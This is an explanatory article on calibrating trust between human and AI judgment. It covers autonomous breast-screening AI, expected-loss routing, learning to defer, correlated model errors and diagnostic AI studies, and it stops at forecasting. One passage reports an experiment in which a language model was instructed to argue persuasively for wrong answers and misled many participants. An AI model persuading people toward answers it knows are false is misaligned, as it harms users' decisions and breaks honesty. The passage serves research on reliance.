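# When to Rely on AI Judgment and When to Rely on Human Judgment

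## What trust calibration means

Trust calibration means matching how much one trusts a judge, human or artificial, to how well that judge performs on a given kind of decision. The idea comes from research on pilots, ship crews and factory operators who worked alongside automatic controls. It now comes up mostly with artificial intelligence (AI), as people and institutions work out which decisions to leave to AI, which to keep and which to share.

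Breast cancer screening programmes across Europe have every mammogram (a breast X-ray) read twice. The Berlin company Vara estimates that around 97% of these mammograms are normal, and radiologists are in short supply. In September 2026 Vara announced a CE certificate, the approval a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Where national guidelines permit it, a screening clinic can now choose whether to let an AI report these mammograms alone.

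Whether to rely on AI or human judgment depends on the domain, what the AI can do there and the safeguards around it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the certificate covers only organised screening of the general population, not patients with symptoms. More of those patients' scans will show disease, so the same software would be doing a different job. Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of capability, since a program that reported every screening scan as normal would be right about 97% of the time but miss everyone who needed a further look. Vara has evidence from PRAIM, a trial of AI in breast screening that covered 461,818 women, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. But Constantin notes that the company's headline study tested a different mode from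 the one in the certificate. Good results for an AI working beside a radiologist are only indirect evidence about the AI working alone.

Vara credits its certificate mainly to a system that monitors each site for new X-ray hardware, shifts in daily performance and changes in how many cancers the programme finds. When those signals go outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. This is the company's own account of its product, but it shows that a clinic would be judging the monitoring and the return to radiologists as well as the software.

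### The basic terms

A judgment is an assessment or choice made under uncertainty, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommendation. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the judgment of a human or an AI, whether or not that trust is deserved. Trustworthiness is how well the human or AI performs on a given kind of decision under given conditions. Reliance is acting on the judgment, whether or not one trusts it.

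Scholars have long disagreed about whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or an action. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See that is still central to the field, defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The most widely used definition at the time, from research on organisations, was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Heavy workload or confidence in one's own skill can also keep a person from relying on a system they trust.

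Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose an AI labels 100 scans as normal or abnormal and gets 90 right. One radiologist accepts every label and so makes ten errors, all from overreliance. A second overrules ten labels but can't tell which are wrong, so the choice is effectively random. On average, nine of those ten labels were correct, so this radiologist rejects nine right answers and accepts nine wrong ones, for a total of 18 errors. A third overrules exactly the ten wrong labels and makes no errors. The second and third radiologists followed the AI equally often, but only the third could tell which labels were wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the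 difference.

### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" has two uses in this field, and they are easy to confuse.

A judge's confidence is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often it is right. If an AI gives 200 answers at 80% confidence and 160 are right, its confidence is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are right, or 60%, it is overconfident.

Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in a judge matches the judge's accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 98% of routine screening scans and 82% of scans from patients with symptoms, and a clinic manager expects it to be right about 90% of the time on both. If the clinic sees equal numbers of each, the manager's estimate is correct overall but too low for routine scans and too high for scans from patients with symptoms. The manager will pay for needless checks on the routine scans and skip needed checks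 on the others.

In Lee and See's terms, the manager's trust lacks functional specificity because it applies to the whole system when it should vary with the task. Trust has temporal specificity when it changes as the system or situation changes, for instance after the clinic installs a new X-ray machine. It has good resolution when large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. Someone's trust has poor resolution if they trust a tool that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 98% of the time, even if that level of trust suits one of the two.

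Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. If about 97% of screening scans are normal, a program that gives every scan a 97% probability of being normal has well-calibrated confidence but is no help in finding the abnormal ones. Conversely, a radiologist who has learned that a tool is right about 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence can trust it the right amount, even though it is overconfident. Well-calibrated probabilities do make it easier for the radiologist to decide how much to trust the tool on each scan. However, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tended to produce fluent, confident text and could not reliably express uncertainty.

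### Where the idea came from

Trust calibration grew out of research on people who supervise machines, which was separate from older research comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is choosing to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering the effect on human performance, and leave the operator to do the rest.

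Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the event is that they want to detect. For example, a fault might occur in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm might catch every fault but also sound in 1% of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours, it would catch ten real faults and give about 100 false alarms. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm is being reasonable, but will eventually ignore a real fault. Vara describes a similar problem with the first computer aids for reading mammograms, which flagged too many harmless findings.

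Lee and See describe accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. They therefore aimed to match trust to the automation's capability, rather than simply raise or lower it. They drew this match as a diagonal line on a graph, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

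Automation bias is also part of this history. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. The bias is a tendency, and the act of overreliance can have other causes. For example, someone with no time or means to check an answer may follow a wrong one without being biased. Expertise does not always prevent overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had made up, and programmers who accept insecure code from a model although they know enough to spot the flaw. Experts may also miss errors when they agree with the AI's answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how people choose among AI advisors, cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they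 agree with its conclusion.

Researchers have since applied the framework well beyond the cockpit. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) list medical diagnosis, law enforcement, financial investment and personal advice among its new uses. They object that calibration requires a right answer, which some of these uses lack.

### From advice to delegation

How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what happens between the output and its effect. Breast imaging has used software in several ways over about 25 years. The early tools that Vara describes marked a region of the image for the radiologist to look at but did not rate how suspicious it was. Deep learning tools, which arrived about a decade ago, added that rating. Both are forms of AI advice. The radiologist still reads the whole image and can find a cancer that the software misses.

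Further along, the AI makes the decision and a person, who is formally still in charge, can veto it. Benk and Sokol argue that when a tool proposes a single answer and the user can only accept or reject it, the AI has effectively made the choice. The value of the veto then depends on whether the person has the time, information and inclination to use it. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's verdict can compare it with their own reading, but one who approves a list of verdicts at the end of a shift may add little to the decision. Automation bias is harmful in exactly this setting.

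Delegation means letting an AI's output take effect without a person approving each case. Vara's certificate allows this only for scans that the software classes as clearly normal, which it reports alone. At least one radiologist reads every other scan. IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, is an earlier medical example. Even when a task is fully delegated, people may audit a sample of finished cases or, as with Vara's monitoring, take the work back when performance slips. But an error in an individual case can affect the patient before anyone catches it.

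A clinic can reasonably accept an AI under one of these arrangements and refuse it under another, even though its accuracy may be the same in both. An AI adviser needs to add something to what the radiologist would have seen anyway, while an AI with delegated authority must be good enough to be the only reader of the scans it clears.

### Why "Do you trust AI?" has no single answer

People can't give a good answer to a survey question about whether they trust AI without knowing which system is meant, what task it would do, how much authority it would have and what the alternative is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look for health information with language models, notes that appropriate reliance depends on confidence in one's own judgment and on the available alternatives, as well as on trust in the system. The same AI tool for reading scans might be much worse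 than two experienced radiologists but much better than a six-month wait.

People may also base their trust on different things. Lee and See distinguished performance (what the automation has done so far), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A doctor may think highly of a tool's record but doubt its maker's motives, and a single trust rating won't separate the two. People also trust engineers they have never met because they trust the education and regulation behind the profession, and a CE certificate gives patients a similar reason to trust software.

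People's answers to even a precise question about trust only weakly predict what they will do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and actual dependence on it, and found that on average the correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In a more recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with its advice. The questionnaire asked partly about the intention to rely on the AI, which may explain why its scores predicted behaviour better than broader measures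 do. Low trust was useful in that experiment because it was associated with looking at the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

People sometimes rely heavily on a source they distrust, or rely little on one they trust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them little, partly because social barriers made it hard to ask. A trusting disposition also does not always make people careless. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low.

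None of these correlations shows whether people relied on AI on the right occasions. An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to that. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. Among people who never learned the correct answers, the two kinds of assistant received different ratings for deceptiveness, but the difference did not carry over into behaviour. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that had always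 been right 38%, a gap that could easily be chance.

Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their trust to the assistant's record. Only 21% gave in to the assistant that had misled them four times. The assistant that had earned their trust with four correct answers talked 67% of them out of a right answer.

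## How to decide whether a person or an AI should make a decision

Trust built up over several cases can mislead people, as it did when a reliable assistant talked some of them out of a right answer. A clinic or company that has to choose in advance between a person alone, an AI alone, or some division of cases between them can instead compare the expected loss of each arrangement. Expected loss is the average harm an arrangement does, counting how often each kind of error happens, how harmful each kind is, and the added burden of review and delay. The basic rule is to choose the arrangement with the lowest expected loss.

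### Comparing expected losses

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether each patient in a group is ill, the expected loss is

L = aM + bF + rN + dT

Here M is the expected number of ill patients whom the arrangement misses, and a is the cost of missing one. F is the expected number of false alarms (healthy patients labelled ill), and b is the cost of each. N is the number of cases that a person reviews, and r is the cost of each review. T is the total number of days that patients wait for an answer, and d is the cost of each day. The four costs need a common unit, which could be money, days of healthy life or false alarms.

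Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor catches 80% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy. An AI catches 90% of the ill but clears only 85% of the healthy.

| | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 135 |
| Patients judged correctly | 890 | 855 |
| Loss if a missed case costs 2 false alarms | 130 | 155 |
| Loss if a missed case costs 10 false alarms | 290 | 235 |

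Switching from the doctor to the AI avoids 10 missed cases and adds 45 false alarms, so the doctor is right more often overall. Leaving review and delay aside, the AI is better only if a missed case is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably put the ratio well above 4.5 for an aggressive cancer, but they might put it lower for a mild condition with an unpleasant follow-up test. The choice therefore depends on a value judgment as well as on accuracy, and who should make that judgment is a separate question.

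The break-even point depends on how common the illness is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill and the detection rates stayed the same, the AI would miss one fewer case but raise 49.5 more false alarms. An AI that is worth using in a specialist clinic may therefore not be worth using in general screening, where the illness is rarer.

The effort and delay of human review can also change whether a person or an AI should decide. If each reading by the doctor adds 2% as much loss as a false alarm, 1,000 readings add as much as 20 false alarms, and the AI then has the lower total loss once a missed case is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and defend software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When there is too little time for review, nobody can approve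 each action, and the choice is between letting the system act alone and not automating the action.

This assumes that the doctor and the AI would face the same patients. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable agent has options that people lack and so runs into different problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. So an AI's error rate on the problems people face now may be the wrong number to put in the formula.

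### Routing cases one at a time

The comparison above gives all 1,000 patients to one judge. A router, a rule or program that assigns each case to a person or the AI, can often do better by giving the AI only the cases that suit it.

The oldest such rule is Chow's, from 1970, for automatic classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when the probability that its answer is right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines otherwise.

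If an AI's answer is right with probability p and a wrong answer costs w, acting on the answer has an expected loss of (1 − p) × w. If having a person review the case costs r, passing it to them is better whenever p is below 1 − r/w. For example, when a wrong answer costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proved that no other threshold does as well if the AI's confidence is calibrated.

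Chow's rule assumes the person is equally good at every case, but people do better on some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the router also learns where the person does well and badly. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical melanoma detector that is weak on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those tumours to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the AI's uncertain answer.

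Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a loss for the person and the AI together. If all errors cost the same and review is free, the router should defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right on that case. Once review has a price, a router for scans works through these steps:

1. It estimates the probability that the AI's answer is right on this scan, say 85%.
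2. It estimates the probability that the available radiologist would be right on this scan, say 90%.
3. It takes the cost of a wrong answer, say 10, and of the radiologist's time, say 1.
4. It compares the two expected losses. Using the AI's answer costs 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and deferring costs 0.10 × 10 + 1 = 2, so the AI's answer stands.

With the same costs, Chow's threshold is 90%, so the scan would have gone to the radiologist, at a higher expected loss than letting the AI decide. If the radiologist were right on 98% of such scans, deferring would be the better choice, with an expected loss of only 1.2.

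The radiologist's accuracy is usually the hardest of these numbers to get. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs past cases for which the clinic has the image, the right answer and the radiologist's own decision. They also show that training the AI first and adding the router later can be a mistake. An AI with limited capacity that is trained to be passable on every case may end up good at none, when it could have specialised in the cases the radiologist finds hard.

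In learning to defer, a router is trained to send each case to either an AI or a person. Researchers have usually tested this with simulated people, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Routing each case to either the AI or a radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the router could also send a case to a radiologist along with the AI's suggestion. A router given only the disease in question did as well as any other, so most of the gain may have come from learning which option works best for each disease. But the dataset was small, and the researchers pooled up to ten radiologists into one average reader, whereas a router in a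 real clinic would have to learn the habits of individual doctors.

### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Routing goes wrong when the AI's confidence is not calibrated. Suppose the AI reports 95% confidence on a group of scans but is right on only 80% of them, and the radiologist is right on 98%. With the values used above, the router estimates a loss of 0.5 from the AI's answer and 1.2 from deferring, so it keeps the AI's answer. The true loss from that answer is 2. If the AI is underconfident, radiologists spend time on scans that it had right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more.

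They also tested eight language models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's confidence from how readily it passed cases to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

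Weighing the consequences of acting against those of escalating seems to be the easy part. After training on worked examples, one small model chose correctly between the two almost every time, as long as the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell from 100% to about 84%.

A buyer also can't assume that the most accurate model has the most reliable confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the probabilities they gave. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. The best two did about as well as the one human tester, who had a minute per question and internet access. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer versions have since come out, so the ranking matters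 less than the need to measure confidence separately from accuracy.

A router, which decides whether the AI or a person handles each case, can correct for a known bias, as a radiologist can, but only after someone has collected the records that reveal it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns only from the cases it sends to experts, because nobody checks the AI answers it accepts. If the AI gets lucky on early cases at some confidence level, it can look more accurate than it is. The system then stops sending those cases for review, so the overestimate goes uncorrected. The paper proposes assuming low accuracy until enough reviews have come in, which means sending more cases to experts at the start.

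Saketos and colleagues also account for waiting time. Each deferred case makes later cases wait, so the confidence threshold for letting the AI decide should fall as the backlog grows. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and a review carries a penalty of 1, the threshold is 90% when the queue is empty. It drops to 70% if deferring one more case would add a waiting penalty of 2. They assume that the experts are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes.

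A router can also fail even if its confidence scores were once reliable. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists among the causes a change in how cases relate to correct answers and a second judge who is good at only some cases. A new X-ray machine, for example, could suddenly change how scans relate to correct diagnoses.

### Errors that happen together

Expected loss is an average, and two arrangements with the same average can carry very different risks. If each decision in a batch of 1,000 has an independent 1% chance of error, the average number of errors is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, and more than 20 errors is very rare. Suppose instead that one model makes all 1,000 decisions, with a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes every one of them wrong. Then about 99 batches in 100 have no errors, and the other has 1,000. The average is still 10,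 but the standard deviation is about 100.

If 1,000 errors do exactly 1,000 times as much harm as one, the two arrangements have the same expected harm. But 1,000 errors often do more harm than that. A hospital can call ten patients back within a week but may be unable to call back 1,000 before some come to harm. The shared fault is also harder to discover in advance, because a clinic that ran 50 batches would still have about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

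Most real cases fall in between. If n decisions each have an error probability p and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

√[np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

If 1,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of error, a correlation of 0.1 between errors raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from about 3 to about 32. Doctors' errors are also somewhat correlated, because doctors share textbooks and guidelines, but one model used across a whole health service is a much larger common cause of errors.

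Correlation also weakens the case for a second opinion. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two judges make the same error as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' separate error rates. In the earlier example the doctor misses 20% of ill patients and the AI 10%. Suppose the clinic follows up every patient whom either one flags. With independent errors, they would both miss only 2 of the 100 ill patients. With a correlation of 0.3 they would miss between 5 and 6. If every patient the AI missed were also one the doctor missed, they would miss 10, and the doctor would add nothing but false alarms.

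Leading models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly.

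*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide four to six votes' worth of information on the same questions, which is about twice as much as the models but still far from full independence. The gap looks wider in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

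For newer models, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for questions that every model gets wrong. All 67 models, which came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave wrong answers to the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. That is more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote or router that chooses among the models' answers can get those problems right. However, the figure is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by all 67 models.

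Choosing the second model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download, and used the models' internal activity to infer which statements they judged true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers inferred the verdicts another way. Each model's own error rate mattered more than whether the two came from different families.

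AI work is sometimes more varied. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents each analyse the same data on immigration and support for social policy 20 times. One agent matched the variety of methods that human research teams had used, and the other exceeded it. But when one agent was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates barely changed. An instruction repeated in every run can therefore bias them all in the same way, even when their methods differ.

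### Decisions that cannot be undone

The harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone can reverse it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility above severity, the time available and its other criteria for limiting automation, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. An agent can draft an email or flag a database entry under light supervision, but sending the email or deleting the database calls for stricter limits on its authority.

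Reversibility is harder to judge than these examples suggest. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup of a private file may meet all three. But restoring it can erase work that a colleague added later, and a backup can't undo the effect of a public message that people have already read. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class. An institution that relies on an undo function should test whether it restores the earlier state.

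A reversible action may still do serious harm before someone reverses it. A bank can unfreeze an account that an AI froze by mistake, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Waghmare and Sufi therefore consider reversibility in addition to severity. In the medical example, one reason to set a high penalty for missing a cancer is that it may spread before anyone looks again, whereas a further test can clear up a false alarm.

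When a decision is irreversible, waiting also has value, which a comparison of acting now with never acting leaves out. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who in 1974 described the "quasi-option value" of staying free to choose differently as information comes in. Suppose an AI has a calibrated confidence of 70% in a diagnosis, and an irreversible operation is worth 10 to the patient if the diagnosis is right and −15 if it is wrong. Operating now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, which is better than the 0 from never operating. But suppose a test can settle the diagnosis in a week, and the wait leaves the patient worse off by 1. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average, because the patient has the operation only if the diagnosis is right.

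The rule works even less well for rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10, but nobody can measure that chance from a few thousand test cases. *Metis AI* cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that when consequences are irreversible, people should give extra weight to the catastrophic ones. Applying that advice only to the AI would favour people by default, although people cause disasters too, and waiting can do irreversible harm to a patient who is getting worse.

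Limiting the size of a disaster is often easier than estimating its probability. If a clinic releases the 1,000 decisions in batches of 100, and checks each batch well enough to catch a shared fault before releasing the next, the fault can spoil at most 100 decisions. The average number of errors it causes falls from 10 to 1, and the standard deviation falls from about 100 to about 10.

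## How human and AI judgment compare in five domains

To compare expected losses, a clinic needs error rates for both its doctors and its AI. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists began comparing the error rates of experts with those of formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with a statistical rule at predicting outcomes such as success in training, parole violations and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly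 more accurate in about 45 to 64 of the studies and clinicians in about 8 to 22, and the rest were close to ties. The formulas kept their advantage even when the clinicians were experienced.

Researchers usually give three reasons why formulas tend to predict better than clinicians. A formula treats identical cases identically, which a clinician may not do. It also weights each fact by how well that fact predicts the outcome. And its weights come from recorded outcomes, whereas a clinician may never learn what became of a patient. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (Dawes, 1979) gives figures that help separate these effects. In one dataset, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnosis. Formulas that copied each clinician's weights but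 applied them consistently reached 0.31. A formula with equal weights reached 0.34, and one with weights fitted to past patients reached 0.46. Consistency alone therefore improved accuracy only a little compared with using data on outcomes.

The lens model equation, which the psychologist Ledyard Tucker put in its usual form in 1964, shows what a clinician would need to do to keep up:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C√[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

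Here r is the correlation between the clinician's judgments and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ is how well a second formula predicts the clinician's judgments. G is how well the two formulas agree. C measures whether the clinician's departures from the second formula predict anything that the best formula misses.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.7 and G is 0.9. If the departures are only noise, C is 0 and the clinician scores 0.38. A formula that copied the clinician but was perfectly consistent would score 0.54. To match the best formula's 0.6, the clinician would need a C of about 0.39, which means many of the departures must be well founded.

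Clinicians are sometimes right to overrule a formula. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man's visits to the cinema but doesn't account for his having just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But the 136 studies suggest that clinicians saw such exceptions more often than they occurred.

Unlike these formulas, language models can read a doctor's notes and so learn about the broken leg. But they can also give different answers to the same case on different runs, which makes them less consistent than a formula. The old results are therefore a reason to test an AI against experts, but not to assume it will outperform them.

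### Medical diagnosis

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On very hard simulated cases, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The hard cases are 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns each one into a simulated consultation. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the published case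 doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A second model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

Using language models as gatekeeper and marker could distort the scores, so physicians checked both. They flagged eight of 508 gatekeeper responses as possible problems but decided that none had given away the diagnosis. They also marked 112 diagnoses themselves. Their marks differed from the model's on five, and they thought the model's mark was too strict on four of those.

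MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the group's work for errors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this step-by-step approach with existing medical AI, which typically takes in all of a patient's symptoms, lab results and scans at once.

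DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells one of the cases. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the five roles, ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

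But most of the advantage over doctors came from the underlying model. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), GPT-5 with a simple prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right, so the five roles added only about four points, or a dozen cases. They also cut the estimated cost of diagnosis by about $3,000 per case, from $8,400. The roles made more difference with GPT-5.5, an April 2026 model, raising its accuracy from about 72% to almost 87%. On emergency cases, they barely changed accuracy or cost with either model. Without the roles, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a newer model diagnoses better.

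The comparison group matters a great deal here. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that doctors scored 22% without references, so letting them look things up added 14 points. But the doctors were all generalists working alone. A real patient with symptoms this puzzling would normally see specialists, often a team of them, and the study didn't test any. The results are good evidence that the system outperforms a lone generalist on these puzzles, but not that it outperforms the specialists a hospital can bring in.

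The hard cases are also not typical of medicine. A system that favors rare diseases will do well on them, but could send ordinary patients for needless tests. The system's lead on the emergency cases makes this less worrying. But the hard cases all have a diagnosis to find, so they can't be used to measure how many false alarms the system would raise. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

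A smaller study used real emergency cases, from only 76 patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked from text alone, so the study didn't test what a doctor learns from looking at a patient. Its 12-point lead is much smaller than Microsoft's 33-point lead on simulated emergency cases, though the models, doctors and scoring all differed.

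### Forecasting world events

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison than diagnosis because the events haven't happened yet, so a model can't have read the outcomes in its training data. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that uses such questions to compare language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

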